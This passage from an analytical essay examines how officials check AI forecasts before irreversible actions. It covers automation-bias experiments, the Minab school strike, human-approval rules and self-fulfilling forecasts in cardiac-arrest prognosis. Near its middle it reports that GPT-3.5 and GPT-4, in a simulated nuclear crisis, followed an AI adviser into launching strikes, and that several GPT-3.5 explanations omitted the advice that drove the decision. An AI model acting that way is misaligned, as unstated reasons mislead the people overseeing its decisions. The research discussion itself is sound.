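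Neither test would show how similar the systems' errors are on slopes. The errors could well be more correlated there, because little is published about any one slope and every system would have to rely on the same few documents. Researchers could measure this directly by adding several AI systems to a yearly forecast of real slopes. They would have to repeat the measurement as new models appear, because if more accurate models continue to make more similar mistakes, this year's correlation will be lower than the next generation's.

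## Whether people who approve the action check the forecast

If five AI systems can share a mistake, the town may hope the official who signs the relocation order will notice it. The official can show automation bias, which is following a forecast despite available evidence against it, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a forecast they should have followed. Pushing officials to be more sceptical reduces automation bias but worsens algorithm aversion, so the council needs to know which is the bigger risk.

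### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment that most closely resembles deciding on an irreversible action using an AI forecast comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learnt what North Korea had done. Some participants also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators. They believed the assessment came from a language model trained on military material, but Tao had manipulated it.

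In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the AI give a plainly exaggerated warning.

These percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the result depends on very few launches. The 23-point gap between people with a reliable system and people with none could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from ordering a launch. Tao thinks the effect could be smaller in a real crisis, because people would try harder, or larger, because they would be under more stress and might have had years of good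 experience with the system instead of four rounds.

Following the AI may have been reasonable. It had no information that the participants lacked, but they might have thought it could read 25 indicators better than they could in under two minutes. Four good results are weak evidence for that belief, since a system that is right 80% of the time will be right four times in a row about 41% of the time. Tao also had no group with a human adviser. If people would have launched just as readily on a confident general's advice, the problem is deference to advice from any source, and replacing the AI with a person wouldn't solve it.

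### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared human and AI advisers. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it more often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing.

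Willingness to switch also depended on people's knowledge of AI and experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate from their model that, with AI advice, people with the least background would switch in 20% of rounds, people in the middle in 25%, and people with the most in 16%. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but switching isn't a mistake when the advice is correct, and few people were near the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both AI knowledge questions correctly. The results therefore don't show that a short course would make a council's officials worse at using AI advice.

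In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the figures were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

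Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for skill didn't remove the difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public was also surveyed three years earlier, in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

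Cadets reportedly rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are hard to believe because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject it about nine times in ten when it was right. The count probably includes rounds where somebody's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they left those rounds out, but they report 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice were counted. The study is reasonable evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but it can't show how common algorithm aversion is.

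### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have more expertise than most of these participants, and more at stake in their everyday decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

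The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the gap averaged about 28 points in the cases with errors.

The wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had training, reference works and about 12 minutes a case. This matters to a council that is counting on its official to catch mistakes, even if wrong advice from any source would have the same effect. The trial can't rule that out because no group received wrong advice from a colleague. It also had no group without advice, so part of the gap in scores may come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled by the errors.

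### Persuasive explanations

Asking the forecaster for its reasons might help an official notice an error, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that got ten of them right. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that most affected the answer, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

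| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed for people to gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The last column, which is calculated from the other two, hardly changes from row to row. This suggests that explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Because this AI was right 83% of the time, following it more often was still a good idea on average. But that average counts every mistake equally, and ten correct parking forecasts don't make up for relocating a town's residents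 by mistake.

The study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. Columbia University's account of the study describes expertise as a firewall (Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did.

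In half of the conditions, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, and in the other half they saw it first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. But when people saw the AI's answer first, more of them were right only on the images the AI got right. The increase was about 8 points among the public, which could have been due to chance, and 19 points among doctors who saw written explanations.

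### Why greater reliability can reduce checking

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Relying more on an accurate system is partly sensible. Suppose an official is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI about 90%, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in 96% of disagreements, and the official should defer to it more often.

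An official who approves actions may stop checking a system's forecasts if it is rarely wrong. Someone who reviews one forecast a week will see about five errors a year from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every two years from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. With the more accurate system, the reviewer gets almost no practice at spotting errors, and each review feels like a waste of time.

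Less checking can still leave the town better off if the forecasts improve enough. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and the official catches 70% of its errors, 3% of its forecasts are wrong and get through. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and the official catches only 10% of its errors, 0.9% get through. But if the town assumes that the official still catches 70%, it will put that figure at 0.3%. It might then decide against drains or a second road out because it overestimates how many errors the official catches.

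In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects people to overrate a technology when it is new, then go through "trust gaps" in which it works better than they believe. AI forecasters have improved so quickly that both errors are possible in the same office. An official who remembers the bots losing clearly to professionals in 2025 may trust them too little on ordinary questions, while a colleague who has watched them predict supplier bankruptcies correctly all year may trust them too much on whether a slope will collapse.

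### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site. Maven helped identify targets rather than forecast an event, so the case is relevant only to how people check an AI's output.

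Nobody has officially established what caused the strike on the Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Its title overstates what officials involved in the review said, which was that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but that wouldn't show whether this person checked anything. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reported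 that it had tightened its targeting procedures, which now use more AI to verify intelligence.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most natural remedy is for officials to write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Doctors who answered first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better. Doctors with only conventional references scored 75%.

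This doesn't settle the matter, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors. When an AI is that accurate, moving towards its answer usually helps. Still, neither this trial nor the dermatology study found that answering first improves final accuracy. A better reason to answer first is that it leaves a record and takes only a minute. If an official wrote 10% before seeing a forecast of 30%, the council can see that there is a disagreement to look into.

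The official should keep that estimate from the AI, though. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. This suggests that some of the apparent agreement was probably the AI copying the doctor.

Practice with failures had the largest effect, but in the weakest study. In Tao's experiment, one exaggerated alarm reduced the launch rate from 31.4% to 9.1%. But the final alarm was also designed to look wrong. If it had been right, people who had seen the earlier failure might still have ignored it, and the exercise would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. Drills should therefore include surprising warnings that turn out to be correct, so that officials have to examine the evidence each time.

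The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The doctors in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the harm. The West Point cadets had both military and AI training, but they differed from the public in too many other ways to attribute their results to training. Still, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. People can apparently learn to ask about a system's record before relying on it.

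The best direct evidence supports warning people about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light reliability rating for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning raised the scores.

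The ratings were averages of scores from three language models from different families. Such models may easily spot an error a researcher has planted, but they would probably miss one they all make, such as overlooking the abandoned mine.

An AI checker may also defer to the AI it is checking. Tao ran the nuclear crisis on two older models, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With advice from a system that had been reliable, GPT-4 launched four times and GPT-3.5 nine times, and five of GPT-3.5's explanations didn't mention the advice. Newer models may behave differently, but a town that uses one AI to check another should hide the original forecast until the checker has given its own. The same applies to any military that uses AI to verify AI-supported intelligence.

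### Rules that require human approval

Many rules depend on a person checking the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for many of them. An institution should check which date now applies to its system and whether the system counts as high-risk, since a slope forecast may not.

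The Act doesn't cover purely military systems. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias, according to Kahn and colleagues. Horowitz reports that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

A person can satisfy a requirement for human approval without checking the forecast. Tao's human participants made their own launch decisions, including the 31.4%. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, an assumption "that does not always hold true". Requiring two approvers helps only if they work independently. Two officials who each catch 30% of errors will together catch 51% if their lapses are unrelated, but the second may add almost nothing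 if both start from the same persuasive explanation.

Some people object to these rules for the opposite reason, that people working with an AI that outperforms them often do worse than the AI alone. Medical Economics describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA arguing that this could happen in medicine, where requiring a doctor's approval might make care worse. The objection is plausible for frequent, similar decisions that are easy to score, but much less convincing for relocating a town, because nobody has shown that an AI alone is consistently better at that.

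Approval rules also don't cover inaction, and this gap could matter more to the town than rubber-stamping. If the AI gives the slope a 3% chance of collapse and the council does nothing, there is no order to sign, so nobody has to check the forecast. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test this failure because their participants always gave an answer before any advice arrived. The town could require a named official to sign the decision to stay, say once a year, with the latest measurements attached.

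### What happens outside experiments

None of these experiments followed officials deciding on real irreversible actions. Most participants sorted images or worked through written cases, and their answers had no serious consequences. For nuclear weapons, Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment, because the use of AI there is at such an early stage. Real officials might check more carefully because lives depend on the decision, or less carefully because they are tired, hurried and afraid of being blamed for overruling the computer.

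Institutions could collect some of the missing evidence themselves. For each decision, they could record the official's first estimate, the AI's forecast, the documents the official opened and the final choice, then compare these with what happened where the outcome can be known. A national agency that handles hundreds of slopes, floods and evacuations could learn a lot from these records in a few years, though a town with only one relocation would learn little.

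Approval rates alone wouldn't show whether officials check the forecasts. An official who approves 99% of them may be signing without reading, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. The agency could plant errors in training exercises and count how many its officials catch. A hundred planted errors would measure the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The agency should mix these errors with sound forecasts that look surprising, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.

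## Whether a forecast can be checked once it has been acted on

An agency can learn from its record of forecasts only if it can still see the outcome after it acts. If a town relocates because an AI forecast a landslide, and leaves the slope undrained, people can still see whether the slope collapses. If a government strikes first because an AI gave an 80% chance of attack, nobody finds out whether the attack was coming. If doctors withdraw life support because a forecast gave a patient little chance of recovery, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast, even if the patient would have recovered on life support.

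### Selective labels

The first strike is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned for a hearing, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample.

Suppose an AI forecaster covers 100 crises. It gives a 2% chance of attack in 90 of them and an 80% chance in the other 10, and the government strikes first in those 10. Only the 90 low forecasts can then be scored. If two of those 90 crises end in an attack, the forecaster's Brier score is about 0.02, which is excellent. But nobody can check the 80% forecasts, because there may have been eight attacks coming in those 10 crises or none.

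### Performative prediction

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a forecast of light traffic can prove wrong because it draws drivers onto the road. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts, since any authoritative forecast would change what people did. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a figure that will be correct after people react to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be forecast accurately, however the forecasts affect them, but also shows that accurate forecasts are often undesirable.

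Suppose a bank's savers all trust one forecaster. If the forecaster puts the bank's chance of failing this year below 20%, they leave their money in and the true chance is 2%. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 99%. Forecasts of 2% and 99% would therefore both be exactly right. Their expected Brier scores are about 0.020 and 0.010, and lower is better, so the forecast that causes the bank's likely failure scores better.

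Harford quotes Véliz as saying that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Whoever controls a trusted forecast can use it to bring about what they want. A good accuracy record doesn't rule this out, because steering events toward a forecast also makes it more accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that forecasts are sometimes meant to influence events, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

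Véliz's argument has little force against a forecast of whether rock will move, but more against a forecast that the town will be empty in ten years, because publishing that forecast could lead banks to refuse mortgages and young families to leave. The forecast would then come true even if the slope held.

### Better accuracy and worse decisions

A forecast can do harm even as its measured accuracy improves. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,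 so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

The figures below are illustrative, with 100 patients in each group. The model forecasts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. These forecasts were correct when everyone received treatment. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

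| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more people die, and both scores improve, because the deaths are among patients who already had the worse forecast.

A calibration check would catch the change, since the model still forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would forecast 20%, pass the check, and make radiotherapy for these patients look even more futile. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this general cycle, in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they fit it again.

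van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no useful difference. Either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. So worse calibration can be a good sign. If a region drained 100 slopes with a 30% forecast and only 10 collapsed, the forecaster would seem to have overstated the risk threefold, although acting on it might have prevented 20 collapses.

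The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. These results show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

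Doctors face this problem when a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest. In the United States, 40–80% of comatose survivors die after doctors withdraw life support, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*. Doctors usually withdraw it after a forecast that the patient will have a poor outcome.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate whether patients who died might have recovered with continued treatment. Of 2,391 patients treated in Pittsburgh, 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed every case. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. All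 the reviewers thought so in 16%. In 14% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more.

Nobody can verify these estimates. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make such judgments from similar deaths. The study shows most clearly that the raw record allows a wide range of answers. The share of patients with a good outcome is 26% if all the uncertain cases would have ended badly and 86% if they would all have ended well.

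An earlier study, *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023), used data on 1,254 patients to test how this affects a prediction model. One model counted death after treatment was withdrawn as a failure to wake, while another treated whether those patients would have woken as unknown. The first systematically predicted a lower chance of waking for the patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn. Elmer reported in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *April Journal Club* (2023) that both models had an average AUC of 0.93, so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the difference. Elmer conceded that treating every such outcome as unknown is probably too extreme, since doctors often have good grounds for withdrawing treatment.

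Doctors can learn the same wrong lesson without a computer. Elmer recalled a senior colleague who believed that patients with one disease and a very high blood lactate never recovered. The colleague advised families accordingly, they usually agreed to comfort care, and the deaths reinforced the belief. The colleague wanted to know

P(recovery | test result, treatment continued),

but experience was supplying

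P(recovery | test result, treatment withdrawn),

which is close to zero whatever the test shows.

The most reassuring evidence comes from places where doctors kept treating patients. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. Sixteen had at least two unfavourable results on their latest tests from the first 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome a year later. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal of treatment had little or no influence on the results, also found no false predictions of a poor outcome when two recommended tests agreed.

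With only sixteen patients, there would be a 19% chance of seeing no good outcomes even if each patient had a 10% chance of one. But the other two studies agree with this one, which makes it unlikely that such forecasts are mainly self-fulfilling.

That reassurance applies to late forecasts based on several tests. Within the first week, one of 15 patients with two unfavourable results did well. Among patients who recovered, the share of false alarms rose from 3% to 18% when their first reflex test was used instead of their last. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals based on a poor neurological forecast came within 76 hours of the arrest. The two-test rule identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly, so many decisions must rest on weaker evidence. In the hospital records examined in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma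 Patients*, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

### What the record is worth for the next decision

Forecasts that are followed by withdrawal of treatment look almost perfect when scored against deaths, because the withdrawal itself can lead to death. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment after a neurological forecast, and 68 of them died in the hospital. A company could truthfully advertise a 99% match between such forecasts and outcomes, but that figure would not show whether the next patient should have treatment withdrawn.

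Suppose 5% of patients with a certain test result would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from 95 out of 100 and continue it for the other five. There is a 77% chance that none of the five recovers, which would leave the hospital with 100 cases and no recoveries. If doctors had continued treatment for 50 of the patients, the chance of seeing no recoveries would be 8%. An AI that learned from the 100 cases with no recoveries would predict that the next patient had almost no chance of recovering, and doctors might then withdraw treatment from every patient with that test result.

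*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* accepts that withdrawing treatment can be highly reasonable, but points out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of prediction, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts escape accountability, and that they turn into feedback loops because nobody corrects them. The data behind a forecast can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies patients a blood-oxygenating machine if their forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improve, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit.

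The value of delay is similarly hard to check. A doctor who waits another week before withdrawing treatment learns more about that patient and adds to the evidence for later ones. A hospital that always withdraws treatment early never sees the cases in which waiting would have helped, so its records will make delay look less useful than it is.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

In a silent trial, an AI makes forecasts about live cases but the people making the decisions don't see them. This works well for forecasts of slope collapses, because the forecasts can't influence anyone and every collapse is visible. In intensive care, doctors still withdraw treatment from some patients based on their own judgment, and the trial can't show whether those patients would have survived if treatment had continued.

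D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses loans to show what one can still learn when some outcomes are never observed. Suppose officers approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those default. An AI scored alongside them would have approved 600 of the same people, of whom 48 defaulted, and 100 people whom the officers refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have defaulted, so the AI's default rate could be anywhere from 7% to 21%, compared with 10% for the officers. The range widens with every refused applicant the AI would have accepted. In a hospital, the equivalent cases are patients whose treatment the doctors stopped but the AI would have continued, and these are the most important cases for a silent trial to settle.

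Comparing clinicians or places with different thresholds can fill some of this gap. Suppose one hospital withdraws treatment from 60% of its comatose patients and 20% of all its patients recover, while a second withdraws from 40% and 24% recover. If the patients and the rest of their care are alike, the second hospital treated an extra 20 patients in every 100 and saw four more recoveries, so about one in five of those extra patients recovered. But the hospital that withdraws less may also be better at treating people, which could explain some or all of the difference in recoveries.

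Random assignment addresses the problem that acting on a forecast can hide whether it was right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare. D'Amour describes a proof that such a trial can measure the difference in errors between decisions made with and without AI help, even though many individual outcomes stay hidden. The trial needs many similar decisions, and the two groups must sometimes decide differently from each other.

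When no outcome exists, researchers can substitute expert judgment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests doing this in cases where experts consistently agree. This is a weaker remedy because agreement may reflect a shared habit, such as the belief about lactate. In the Pittsburgh review, experts disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%.

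Forecasts of intermediate signs are easier to score than forecasts of the final outcome. On day three, an AI could forecast what a patient's brain recording will show on day ten, or how far a slope will move by next month. Before a possible war, it could forecast whether missiles will leave their bases by Friday. Scoring these forecasts would expose a system that misreads the evidence, as long as nobody acts before the forecast date. It can't show that the sign leads to the outcome. For example, an AI could correctly forecast every missile movement but still be wrong about whether the other side meant to fire.

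Evidence on that link must come from forecasts that nobody acted on. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that a hospital followed patients whose treatment continued despite poor findings and found no unexpected late recoveries. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that developers draw on such cases and give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Patients who keep receiving treatment may differ from the rest, for instance because their families saw signs of hope, so their recovery rate can't simply be applied to everyone.

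An institution can check more forecasts by requiring a minimum wait before anyone acts on them. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a trial protocol, generally forbids withdrawing life support because of a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours. It also has an outside doctor make the forecast without recommending whether to withdraw support. But according to Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication*, clinicians consider self-fulfilling forecasts unavoidable because waiting keeps some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

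### Where no remedy is available

A forecast that prompts a first strike on a nuclear power is probably the hardest to check. A silent trial, in which forecasts are recorded but not acted on, would mostly cover months without a crisis, and no other government faces the same crisis with a higher threshold for striking. Past alarms on which nobody acted are worth studying, but they are few, and each involved different leaders and weapons. The same problem arises in medicine if every hospital withdraws treatment after the same test result. Nobody can then compare hospitals or find patients whose treatment continued, and a silent trial would record only deaths.

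In these cases, someone who wants to act on the most accurate probability can still apply the action threshold, but can't use forecasters' scores to tell which forecaster is most accurate. The relevant probability is the chance of attack if nobody strikes, or of recovery if treatment continues, and once someone strikes or treatment stops, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. The most they can do is check whether the same action is best across a wide range of probabilities.

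People who look for an action that will turn out acceptably even if the forecast is wrong start from a range of possible futures, so they lose less. But they can't check their choice afterwards either. Their regret, meaning how much worse they did than they would have with the best alternative, depends on which future came about, and after a first strike nobody knows how much harm holding back would have done.

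Waiting before acting lets people see whether the forecast was right. The patient can usually wait, so this is a reason for the patient to delay. A government that waited would also learn whether the attack was real, but it might learn this by being attacked. Submarines or shelters that let a country survive an attack and respond later would make waiting less dangerous, but a government has to build them before the crisis.

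The case for demanding reasons becomes stronger because no accuracy score can replace them. But a reason such as "patients like this never recover" may come from the same record of patients whose treatment was withdrawn. A family or a council should give more weight to reasons that don't depend on that record, such as a scan showing how much of the brain has died. If a claim is based on experience with past patients, they should ask how many of those patients continued to receive treatment.
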